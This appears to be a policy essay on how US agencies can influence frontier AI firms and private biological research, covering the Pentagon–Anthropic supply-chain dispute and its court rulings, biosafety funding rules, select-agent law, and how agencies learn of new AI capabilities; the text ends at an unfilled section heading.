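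Frontier AI companies are too expensive for a government agency to control by buying shares. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Estimates of its value that week ranged from about $1.3 trillion, in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, to "almost $2 trillion", from a CNBC interviewer quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A stake of one per cent would have cost at least $12 billion, about three times DARPA's annual budget, and would have been far too small to give control.

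Export controls apply even to companies that want nothing from the Pentagon. The government can use them to close off a foreign market, and companies sometimes redesign products in response. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, built slower versions for China to stay within earlier American limits, so the government changed what the company made without paying for it.

But the Commerce Department issues the licences, and its priorities may differ from the Pentagon's. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists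 both firms as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of these chips by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

The controls also need constant updating. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address the loophole. Members of both parties now want to put tighter limits in the annual defence bill. One drawback for the government is that American chip makers lose sales and fear falling behind foreign competitors. The controls also do much less to steer American model developers, since a ban on selling chips to China does not affect what Anthropic or OpenAI trains at home.

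### Contracts, compulsory orders and exclusion

The Pentagon can demand in a contract whatever a company will accept in exchange for the work. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards with the same ceiling that year.

These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's award was worth at most $100 million a year. The company later estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic was suing over the harm, so it had reason to choose a high figure, but even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the award's annual value. The company's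 share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the entire award.

The Pentagon therefore had little to gain by withholding only the award. It had more leverage through the many contractors that used Claude in their own products, because they needed to keep the Pentagon's business.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause governs what the department may do with a model, but not how or how quickly the developer trains it. Contracts can also require companies to share information, as a Senate bill on incident reporting by AI contractors would do, but a company that dislikes any of these terms can decline the work.

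The Pentagon had earlier published a strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the department made this coherent strategy a conflicted one by threatening and punishing Anthropic.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a stronger power over supply. He can put defence orders ahead of a company's other business, and an earlier administration also used the Act to require reports from AI developers. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Act to make the company provide Claude without its usage restrictions. He chose to exclude the company instead, so the judges in the Anthropic cases did not have to decide whether the Act allows that use.

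The practical value of a Pentagon demand would depend on where the restrictions on the model lie. If they exist only in the contract, the company could hand over the same model under new terms. If they come from the model's training, the company would have to train a replacement, because developers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. The Pentagon would then be ordering engineers to do difficult work they opposed, and its officials would find it hard to tell a poor effort from an honest failure.

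A forced order might also deter future suppliers. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford humanities scholar Michele Elam describes students who hope to found technology companies and ask whether the government will take their inventions or destroy their businesses if they disagree with its policies. This evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates the drawback that Johansen and Kruck expect when a state tightens control.

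A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon remove a supplier's products from its systems and restrict their use in defence work. Contractors bear much of the burden because they must find and replace the products. The designation does not oblige the company to make anything, and the company can still sell to everyone else. The Pentagon also loses a product it may have found useful.

### The dispute with Anthropic

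When the dispute began, defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and a Pentagon security agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Before the dispute, the Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk.

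In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude to allow "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law without AI's abilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change supplier.

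When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, or be either designated a supply-chain risk or compelled under the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security and use of the Act implies that it is essential to it.

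Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had just written the memo that justified the designation. The day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

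Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how much depended on the wording of the statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
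| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not first given the company a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said the government could have done so quietly, and she found no evidence that officials really feared sabotage. They had kept negotiating with the company after the designation, and in April they were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model for cybersecurity.

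Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the government did not need to show a bad motive under the other statute. He considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks a way for Anthropic to "manipulate" the product. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also thought Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing each use of Claude. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

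The judges also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by technical means. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training.

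Both descriptions can be partly right. A model can retain trained behavior after its developer has lost access to it, so it could refuse a request at a bad moment even without a remote switch. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025, but it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each model before approving it for operations. The evidence supports a concern about reliability much better than it supports Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

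The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or limit an important technology creates an operational risk, whether or not it intends sabotage. The institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In the collection by Langlotz and colleagues, Amy Zegart, a national security scholar at Stanford, adds the democratic argument that nobody elected Anthropic. She compares the company to a maker of one F-35 component demanding a veto over how the aircraft is used in combat.

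The comparison is a strong argument against letting a company approve individual missions. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called in real time. Such calls would be hard to manage in a war. But the limits were fixed in advance. The Pentagon could read them before it signed, and a customer that dislikes a product's conditions can normally buy something else.

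In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law against hostile acts such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford professor of radiology, agrees with Zegart that companies should not set military strategy, but he thinks the government should not threaten a company's existence over its values. The outside briefs for Anthropic came from 149 former judges, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

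The ruling could reach well beyond AI. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for non-payment could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. On that reading, the government could designate suppliers for ordinary commercial features.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

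Two days later, and a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two restrictions in the court cases. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". But the Pentagon had found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

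### Punishing a company and directing its work

Critics of the Institute for Progress could reply that the government can still regulate companies even though it has lost its influence as a funder. It can ban a product or license its makers without paying for any of their research, as when nuclear power companies needed federal permission and federal fuel. If they are right, an agency's small share of AI spending may matter less than it seems.

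The Anthropic dispute gives this objection some support. The February announcements affected the company's business more than any threat to cancel a $200 million award could have. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

But the government got much of that effect by exceeding its powers. Anthropic's estimate of billions in lost revenue assumed that it would lose all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors. Lin struck down the measures broad enough to cause this. The surviving designation excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors may use it elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit judges called the harm a "relatively contained risk" in April when they refused to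 suspend the designation during the case, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

The Pentagon could remove Anthropic from its supply chain, but it could not pressure the company into accepting the terms Hegseth wanted. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and investors kept buying. In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

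The designation may have more influence on other companies. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The timing does not show that fear played a part, since OpenAI may have wanted the business anyway. However, trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment. A company with less private money than Anthropic would have more reason to give in.

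Katsas's reasoning could extend this influence from contract terms to the models themselves. Because he counted restrictions in a model's training as manipulation, a developer that wants to avoid a designation now has a reason to train models that refuse fewer military requests. But while the Pentagon can use the threat of designation to discourage features it dislikes, it can't use it to obtain a new capability by a certain date.

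An agency that wants to direct development has to specify the work, check progress and have something to offer or withhold along the way. DARPA does all of this through staged contracts, and regulators can do much of it too. Aviation regulators, for example, set safety requirements for a new airliner and examine its design before it can carry passengers, even though they do not pay for the aircraft. Congress could give an agency similar authority over frontier AI models, which the Pentagon cannot get by calling a supplier a risk, but it would have to pass a law and fund enough experts at the agency to judge the companies' work.

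The objection is therefore right about the state as a whole but much weaker for a single agency. Congress can still impose rules on AI developers, while the Pentagon can use only the powers Congress has already given it. The strongest power it has used against an AI company only allowed it to stop buying from that company and make its contractors do the same.

More control for the Pentagon could also mean fewer safeguards. In this dispute, the department wanted to remove two limits that the company wanted to keep on its model. Zegart thinks the department had good reasons, because strict rules about human involvement could hamper even a defence against an incoming nuclear missile. Amodei thought the technology was not ready. If the Pentagon had been able to dictate terms, as it could with the first integrated circuits, it would have got a model with fewer restrictions.

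## Biosafety rules that apply only to federally funded research

Since 1976, American biosafety agencies have relied on attaching safety conditions to research money, the kind of leverage the Pentagon used unsuccessfully with Anthropic. The conditions bind only the laboratories that accept the money. The main exception is a law on possessing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which applies regardless of who pays for the work.

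NIH has no general power to regulate laboratories, so it cannot order a company to set up a safety committee. Instead, it writes its safety rules into the terms of each award, and the institution agrees to them when it takes the money. NIH can decline to fund a university that has no safety committee, and it can suspend or end funding if an institution breaks the rules.

NIH's current rules on genetically altered material apply to NIH-supported institutions, not just to individual grants, according to a comparison table from the agency (NIH, 2026). A small grant can therefore bring much of a university's genetic engineering under federal rules.

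### Recombinant DNA and the failed bills

In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that a harmless bacterium might accidentally become highly infectious. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history prepared for Congress, an academy panel then called for a pause on certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. NIH turned their report into its Guidelines, issued in June 1976.

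The Guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require the scientists they funded to follow them, but companies working with private money still did not have to. Genentech, founded in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant DNA, was one of these companies. In July of that year, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to look for every possible way to get all sectors to follow the Guidelines.

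Congress considered several ways of doing so in 1977 and 1978. The bills ranged from halting the research until someone had assessed the risks to licensing researchers and laboratories. Four committees held long hearings. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

Historical accounts give several reasons. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, some members of Congress wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, feared that conflicting local restrictions or an inflexible national law would stifle the research. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015)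 also cites a feud between two House chairmen and says that Kennedy postponed action on the Senate bill he sponsored in September 1977. It reports that his bill died in a House committee, which conflicts with Johnson's account. Johnson's account is probably more reliable on procedure, because she wrote it only a few years after the events and lists each step the bills took.

Scientists were also becoming less worried. In December 1978, NIH issued a looser version of the Guidelines with a procedure for further changes, having concluded that the original was unnecessarily strict. The revision had taken a long time, as Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. NIH relaxed the rules twice more in 1980. In 1981 it exempted most work with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a strain that scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies.

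A more modest bill also failed. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed requiring anyone not covered by the Guidelines to notify the health secretary of their genetic engineering work. The government would have learned about private companies' work without requiring them to get permission, but Congress took no action.

According to Johnson, most companies chose to follow the Guidelines anyway, although she gives no figures and doesn't describe any check on their compliance. They had reason to cooperate, because a serious accident could have revived the bills in Congress, and several states and cities had passed their own rules. Voluntary compliance became a lasting part of the system, and the 1994 Guidelines had a section on it (Federal Register, 1994).

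In 1981 the scientists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines voluntary for everyone, including universities. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This preserved the 1976 division between funded and unfunded research.

This history is weak evidence that voluntary rules work. Companies seem to have cooperated, and the disaster that some scientists feared did not happen. But early estimates of the danger were probably too high, so there may have been little for the rules to prevent.

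### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration combined two sets of federal rules into one policy. One set covered dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The other covered research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, federally funded institutions had prepared for the new policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

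In his order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. NIH could act quickly because the researchers were its own grant recipients. On 18 June 2025, it gave them 12 days to review their portfolios and report any project that met the definition (Elliott, 2025).

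In Section 5 of the order, Trump gave the White House science office 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research conducted without federal funding. The strategy also had to cover the screening of DNA orders. If officials found that they lacked the legal authority, they were to draft legislation by the same date.

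The replacement for the 2024 policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund "potential" cases, where experts see a non-trivial chance of a dangerous result, only after an independent federal review body concludes that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A White House group will monitor advances at the intersection of AI and biology.

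An institution with federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including privately funded work. Once a year, it must tell its main federal life-science funder about any potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function research that it does with other money. The policy counts companies as research institutions, so a biotechnology firm with a single federal grant has the same duties. In principle, a small DARPA award to a company could therefore give the government some warning about the company's other work. The company could avoid these duties by turning the award down.

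The government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warned that failing to do so might affect their chances of getting federal grants and contracts later. According to the first footnote of the U.S. Government policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. The policy leaves private research to an interagency working group that "will" explore the options. Since this wording came more than eight months after the deadline in section 5, it suggests that officials had not yet put a full strategy for private research into effect. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the same position.

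Even the rules for funded institutions are not yet fully in place. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels. Until the guidance and the federal review body are ready, agencies must keep funding suspended even for potential cases.

NIH is separately replacing the 1976 Guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, would extend them from genetically altered material to natural pathogens, toxins and other biohazards that threaten human health. It would apply to all such biomedical research at any institution with NIH funding, even if NIH did not pay for the project. NIH cannot bind other institutions, so it asked the public how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on 19 October.

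### The select agent rules

Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, including the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. A 2002 law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, requires those who possess, use or transfer them to register with the government. Companies and universities must register even if they receive no federal money. Some exemptions apply, for example to a hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample and promptly destroys it or passes it on.

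The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme. To register, a laboratory names a responsible official, describes its intended work, and prepares safety, security and emergency plans. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before a laboratory receives or renews its registration, which lasts up to three years, and can also arrive unannounced. The laboratory needs approval to send an agent elsewhere or conduct certain experiments, and must immediately report a theft, loss or release.

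The select agent rules carry penalties that do not depend on federal funding. Someone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. A 2002 law also set civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the government has since raised them with inflation.

The list works well for known dangers, because an inspector can compare a freezer's contents with the registration, but it is much less useful for new ones. A researcher could make an unlisted microbe more dangerous than a listed one without having to register. In 2021 the government listed certain laboratory hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the earlier SARS virus, but did not list the COVID-19 virus itself. The rules also do not apply to a genetic design on a computer until someone makes it into material that they cover.

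The July 2026 policy tries to solve this problem for funded research by assessing its possible consequences. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, contrasts this approach with earlier frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change, arguing that lists cannot cover everything biology may produce. But assessing consequences requires more judgement than checking a list. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions will need defensible ways to tell whether research poses a "substantial risk" of a harmful outcome, which rules out federal funding, or only the potential for one, which does not.

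The United States therefore applies its broad definition of dangerous research only to institutions that receive federal money. The law that also binds private laboratories covers only listed organisms and toxins.

### One project in three laboratories

Suppose a scientist wants to alter a microbe that is not on the select agent list. The work is lawful and has a medical purpose, but experts see a real chance that the altered microbe would spread more easily. The scientist could propose the project at a university with NIH funding, at a company that pays for all its own research, or at a company that also pays for all its own research but is registered to hold a select agent. The table is based on the assumption that the July 2026 policy is fully in operation.

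| Laboratory | Who must review the project | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| University, if NIH pays | The scientist, a university panel, NIH and the federal review body | NIH, before it decides on funding |
| University, if a private foundation pays | The university | Its main federal life-science funder, once a year |
| Self-funded company | Nobody outside the company | Nobody |
| Company with a select agent, if the project uses the unlisted microbe | Nobody outside the company | Nobody |
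| Company with a select agent, if the project uses that agent instead | The select agent programme, as part of registration | The select agent programme |

At the university, the scientist must state in writing whether the project might be dangerous gain-of-function research. A panel of at least five experts helps weigh the project's risks and benefits before the application goes to NIH. If NIH is considering funding the project, the scientist and the panel prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. NIH sends these to the federal review body, which should normally make its recommendation within 90 days.

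The panel then reviews the project at least once a year. If the work appears to be research that may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future life-science grants. Institutions must also accept that their compliance affects whether the government pays, so they can face fraud claims if they certify something false.

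The university has fewer duties if a foundation funds the project. It still has to identify the project and include it in an annual report, and its biosafety committee has to apply the NIH Guidelines to the genetic work. But the federal review body does not have to approve the project, and the government may not learn about it until months after it begins.

A self-funded company can start a project without telling any federal biosafety agency. It must still follow other laws, such as those requiring it to protect its workers and to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration before testing a resulting drug in people. Its city may have biosafety rules, and a DNA supplier may question its order. None of these safeguards reliably gives a federal agency a chance to consider the project before it begins.

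Holding a select agent adds little oversight to a company's project if the project uses another microbe. Inspectors visit the building to check the listed agent, though they might notice something else worrying while there. If the company switched the project to its select agent, it would have to stay within the work described in its registration or request an amendment, and it might also need specific approval, depending on the experiment. Even then, the select agent programme would not necessarily carry out the broad assessment of risks and benefits that the university needs for NIH funding.

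### Whether private research should stay outside

Companies already have reasons to be careful. An accident could injure their staff, destroy an expensive laboratory and lead to lawsuits. Insurers may demand precautions or charge more for risky work. Supporters of light regulation can argue that these pressures achieve much of what stricter rules would, without making companies disclose their plans to officials and risk leaks to competitors.

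Regulation would also take time and staff. Under the July policy, institutions must set up panels, train researchers every year and keep records of their decisions. A start-up with a dozen employees can't spread the cost across hundreds of grants, as a large university can. Because the policy's definition is so broad, companies might also spend a good deal of money showing that harmless projects pose no danger.

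The best evidence for this side comes from the 1970s. A strict law passed in 1977 might have turned exaggerated fears into rules that only another law could relax, whereas NIH was able to revise its Guidelines repeatedly within a few years. Some researchers moved to avoid the uncertainty. Biogen, a biotechnology company founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva, according to Xconomy, and others also went abroad. A similar loss today could deprive the United States of medicines and defences against disease as well as jobs. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* warned in 2025 that the order put at risk research that protects Americans from biological threats.

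Liability is a weak safeguard against the worst accidents. A pandemic could cause trillions of dollars of damage, far more than any biotechnology company could pay or insure against, so the company would bear only a small part of the cost. Victims might also be unable to prove where an outbreak began. Courts usually act after the harm has occurred. An insurer might learn of a risky project early, but it has no general duty to tell a public health agency.

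The evidence on competitiveness is more mixed than Biogen's move suggests. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a binding law regulating recombinant DNA work in 1977, but this did not keep the industry out. Biogen later made the city its American base, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Companies may have accepted the rules because they were predictable, or because they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

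A scientist barred by funding rules from using federal money for a dangerous project may also find a private backer and continue with less oversight. No one knows how often this happens, because self-funded companies have no duty to report such projects. Neither the government nor critics of the present rules can show whether private laboratories do much dangerous work or little.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* accepts that excessive regulation could slow American medicine, but argues that weak rules could permit catastrophic misuse. It proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a register of owners. These requirements would apply to self-funded companies as well as universities. The government would then know who has the means to do certain work, but not what they plan to do with the equipment.

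Stevenson's 1980 proposal would deal with that gap more directly, and a modern version could be much narrower. Congress could require any laboratory to notify an agency before starting the few kinds of research that worry experts most, keep the notices confidential, and penalize laboratories that fail to file them. Small companies would file notices for a handful of projects instead of setting up a full review system. The agency would also need enough specialists to read the notices and the legal authority to act if a notice described something dangerous.

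## How agencies learned of advances, and why they now learn late

A notification law like the one Stevenson proposed would replace information that agencies used to get as a by-product of funding research. When DARPA paid the leading teams in a field, it read their reports and hired some of their staff. It could also use journals and patent applications to learn about work it had not funded. Agencies learn much less from these sources when a company pays for its own research, keeps the results secret and uses a new AI model for weeks before outsiders know it exists.

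### Reports, inventions, papers and people

Agencies get progress reports through research contracts. DARPA contractors typically submit regular technical reports, meet the programme manager to review the work and deliver a final report. The manager learns about failures and half-finished results that nobody would publish, sometimes years before there is a product. Buying a finished model from a self-funded company does not give an agency the same early knowledge, because a customer has no automatic right to reports on the next model.

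Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can own what they invent with federal money if they disclose it to the funding agency. The standard contract clause gives them two months after an inventor reports the invention in writing to the employer's patent staff. The agency receives a technical description, and the government gets a free licence to use the invention. The duty covers only potentially patentable inventions conceived or first made to work under the federal agreement, so it excludes self-funded research. Bayh-Dole also does not cover research funded through the "other transactions" that DARPA uses to attract commercial firms, so DARPA has to negotiate any disclosure terms itself. An AI model's unexpected abilities also fit poorly into a system built around inventions, since no engineer may have conceived them.

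Patent secrecy review covers privately funded inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent office staff look for applications whose publication might harm national security and show them to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office can keep the application secret for a year at a time. Otherwise it normally publishes the application 18 months after filing.

The review begins only when someone applies for a patent. Drug makers usually apply early, because a competitor could analyse a medicine and copy it. An AI company can keep its training methods and model weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet, so secrecy often protects it better than a patent. The review is therefore more useful for biotechnology than for frontier AI. But even a biotechnology company has little reason to patent an alarming result it cannot sell.

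When scientists choose to publish a result, agency staff get the methods in enough detail for a specialist to judge them, but usually months after the work and at the same time as foreign governments. Papers are still a fairly good way to follow basic biology, where academic careers depend on publishing, but AI companies can publish a model's test scores without explaining how they achieved them.

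DARPA's recruits from companies and universities bring unwritten knowledge, such as which approaches a laboratory has abandoned, but that knowledge goes out of date as the field advances. Confidentiality agreements may limit what new recruits can share, and company shares make it expensive for employees to leave a company.

Politics can also close this route. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

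Some researchers raise concerns publicly when they leave a company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, said that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to the Associated Press article *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such a statement can lead officials to scrutinize a company more closely, but it does not identify a particular capability to prepare for.

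### What AI developers disclose

With fewer sources of its own, an agency depends more on what developers choose to publish. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured how much large AI developers disclose, scoring them on 100 indicators worth one point each. One indicator in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

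| Edition | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports on the same 100 indicators |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter |

The index itself probably caused much of the rise in 2024. In their reports to the researchers, developers released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

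The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents it as a reversal of earlier progress, but the researchers had changed the questions. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Adding companies cannot explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though stricter indicators might explain part of that drop. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

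For an agency trying to anticipate new capabilities, what companies disclose matters more than their average score. The 2025 edition found that companies were most secretive about training data and computing, information that could help outsiders judge how large a new model is and what its developer wants it to do. A company could score well on many other indicators without giving a government any early warning.

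Public disclosures also reveal little about models that only a company's own staff can use. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or help with research. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026. It published the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities, tests and risks at length, 42 days later, on 7 April. Until then, the public could not read about those risks in any detail.

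Anthropic's safety policy calls for its public risk reports to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its released models. The company's own judgement of the risks therefore determines whether outsiders hear of the model.

Some models are never released to the public. In its statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models involved as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. An agency that waits for a release would not learn of such a model unless something went wrong.

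### Cheap copies

Disclosure is most useful when one organisation controls the technology. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The Institute for Progress gives the example of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them online within weeks. After that, Meta could not have told an agency who had a copy, even if it had cooperated fully.

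Open weights let officials download a model and test it without asking the developer. But they cannot learn from a test who else is using the model, or whether someone has trained it further to remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The estimate is more than a year old, and it covers general ability, so the gap for a particular skill may be longer or shorter. If the estimate still holds, an agency that learns of a dangerous capability on release day has roughly three months to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model.

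In biotechnology, the nearest equivalent is the benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Its user does not have to show the sequence to a supplier or anyone else, unless the manufacturer has built in a check. In 2023 the Institute for Progress expected these machines to become much more powerful and available to private citizens.

The problem is less severe with DNA synthesizers than with AI models, because a copied model works as well as the original, while each synthesizer costs money and needs chemicals and a skilled user. The manufacturer knows who first bought each machine and may sell supplies to later owners. An agency could ask for that information, but it would learn who can make DNA, not what they are making.

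### Three warnings in 2026

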